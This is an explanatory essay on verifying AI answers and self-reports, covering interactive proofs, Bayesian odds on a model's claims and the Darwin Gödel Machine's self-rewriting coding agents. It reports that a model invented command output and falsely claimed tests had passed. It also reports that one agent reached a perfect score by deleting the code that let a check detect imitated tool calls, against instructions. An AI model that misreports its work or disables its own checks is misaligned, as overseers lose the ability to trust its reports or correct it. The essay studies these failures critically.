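After training on plain examples of proofs, the model found the right answer far more often than it could prove that answer correct. When the verifier rejected its proof, the answer was still right about 97 per cent of the time. A rejection was therefore only weak evidence that this model's answer was wrong, although an accepted proof does show that the answer is right.

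Gödel's theorem does not prevent any of this, because the model never proves that all its answers are right. Each proof concerns one statement about two numbers, and people have shown separately that the verifier is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan define trust as the assumption that the model never makes a false claim. Users no longer have to assume that, but they do have to trust the verifier, which Amit and colleagues call the "anchor of trust".

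The method also requires a precise definition of a right answer, which exists for greatest common divisors but not for good medical advice. So far, each ability has needed a separately trained model. According to Amit and colleagues, their reward method has since become widely used to train large language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from verifiable reward*. But training a model with a verifier doesn't guarantee that its later answers are right, unless the verifier checks each of those too.

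*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines the case where the verifier is a person. The classical soundness guarantee assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, but a person reviewing an answer may fail to do so.

### What a model's word is worth

A model's bare claim to be reliable is weak evidence for a reason that has nothing to do with Gödel: an unreliable model could make it too. Bayes's rule shows how weak the evidence is:

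odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (chance that a reliable model makes it ÷ chance that an unreliable model makes it)

Suppose a reliable model gets 99 per cent of its answers right, an unreliable one gets 80 per cent right, and a user initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. If 98 per cent of reliable models and 95 per cent of unreliable ones would claim to be reliable, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. The claim raises the probability that the model is reliable from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. If the model instead claims to be unreliable, the ratio is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the probability falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent.

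A short test is far more informative. A reliable model answers 20 questions correctly in a row with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and an unreliable model does so with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The ratio is about 71, so 20 correct answers raise the probability that the model is reliable to almost 99 per cent. This assumes that the test questions resemble the ones the user will ask later and that the model's errors are independent.

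The same rule explains why a proof is valuable. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the chance of acceptance given a wrong answer is 0, so a single accepted proof is enough to show that the answer is right.

A model's comments on its own answers can still be useful if they tend to differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and applies the label "certain" to 90 per cent of its right answers but only 30 per cent of its wrong ones. An answer with this label is right with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 92 per cent. But someone has to measure how often the model applies the label to right and wrong answers, because the model's own estimates would need checking too.

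Reports about a model's own conduct need the same kind of check. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes false reports by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When its input contained a very long record of earlier work, the model tended to write a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command. In one case, it reported that six software tests had all passed and confirmed that its repair worked, although it had not run any of them.

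### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues studied these false reports using the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is useful. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, whether a new tool helps a coding agent depends on how its language model responds to the tool, which is hard to derive from axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change.

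It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and builds it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
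3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks from a coding benchmark, followed by more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. The strongest SWE-bench agents attempted 200 tasks, which implies a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone can't explain such a large gain. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

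Picking the best of many agents tends to overstate the chosen agent's quality somewhat, but the gains also appeared under conditions not used in the selection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved program solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original program. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent.

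Two changes in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. A Gödel machine could have made them only after proving that they would help later. The Darwin Gödel Machine could continue from the weaker agents because they stayed in the archive, and it made less progress when Zhang and colleagues had it keep only the latest working agent. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses this idea more systematically. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants.

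Löb's theorem doesn't constrain these systems, because no agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. But a benchmark covers a limited number of tasks, and an agent can raise its score without getting better at what the designers care about.

This happened in the run that Zhang and colleagues devoted to false reports of tool use. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its program wrote markers into the record. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. To get the full score, its model had to use tools every time the program called it and never imitate a tool call.

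One agent legitimately reached 1.67. Its lineage had tried several fixes, including removing invented tool results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but without solving the problem. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect an imitation.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But the agents could rewrite the code that wrote the markers. They could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions rewrite those rules too, which would leave less of the process outside the agents' control.
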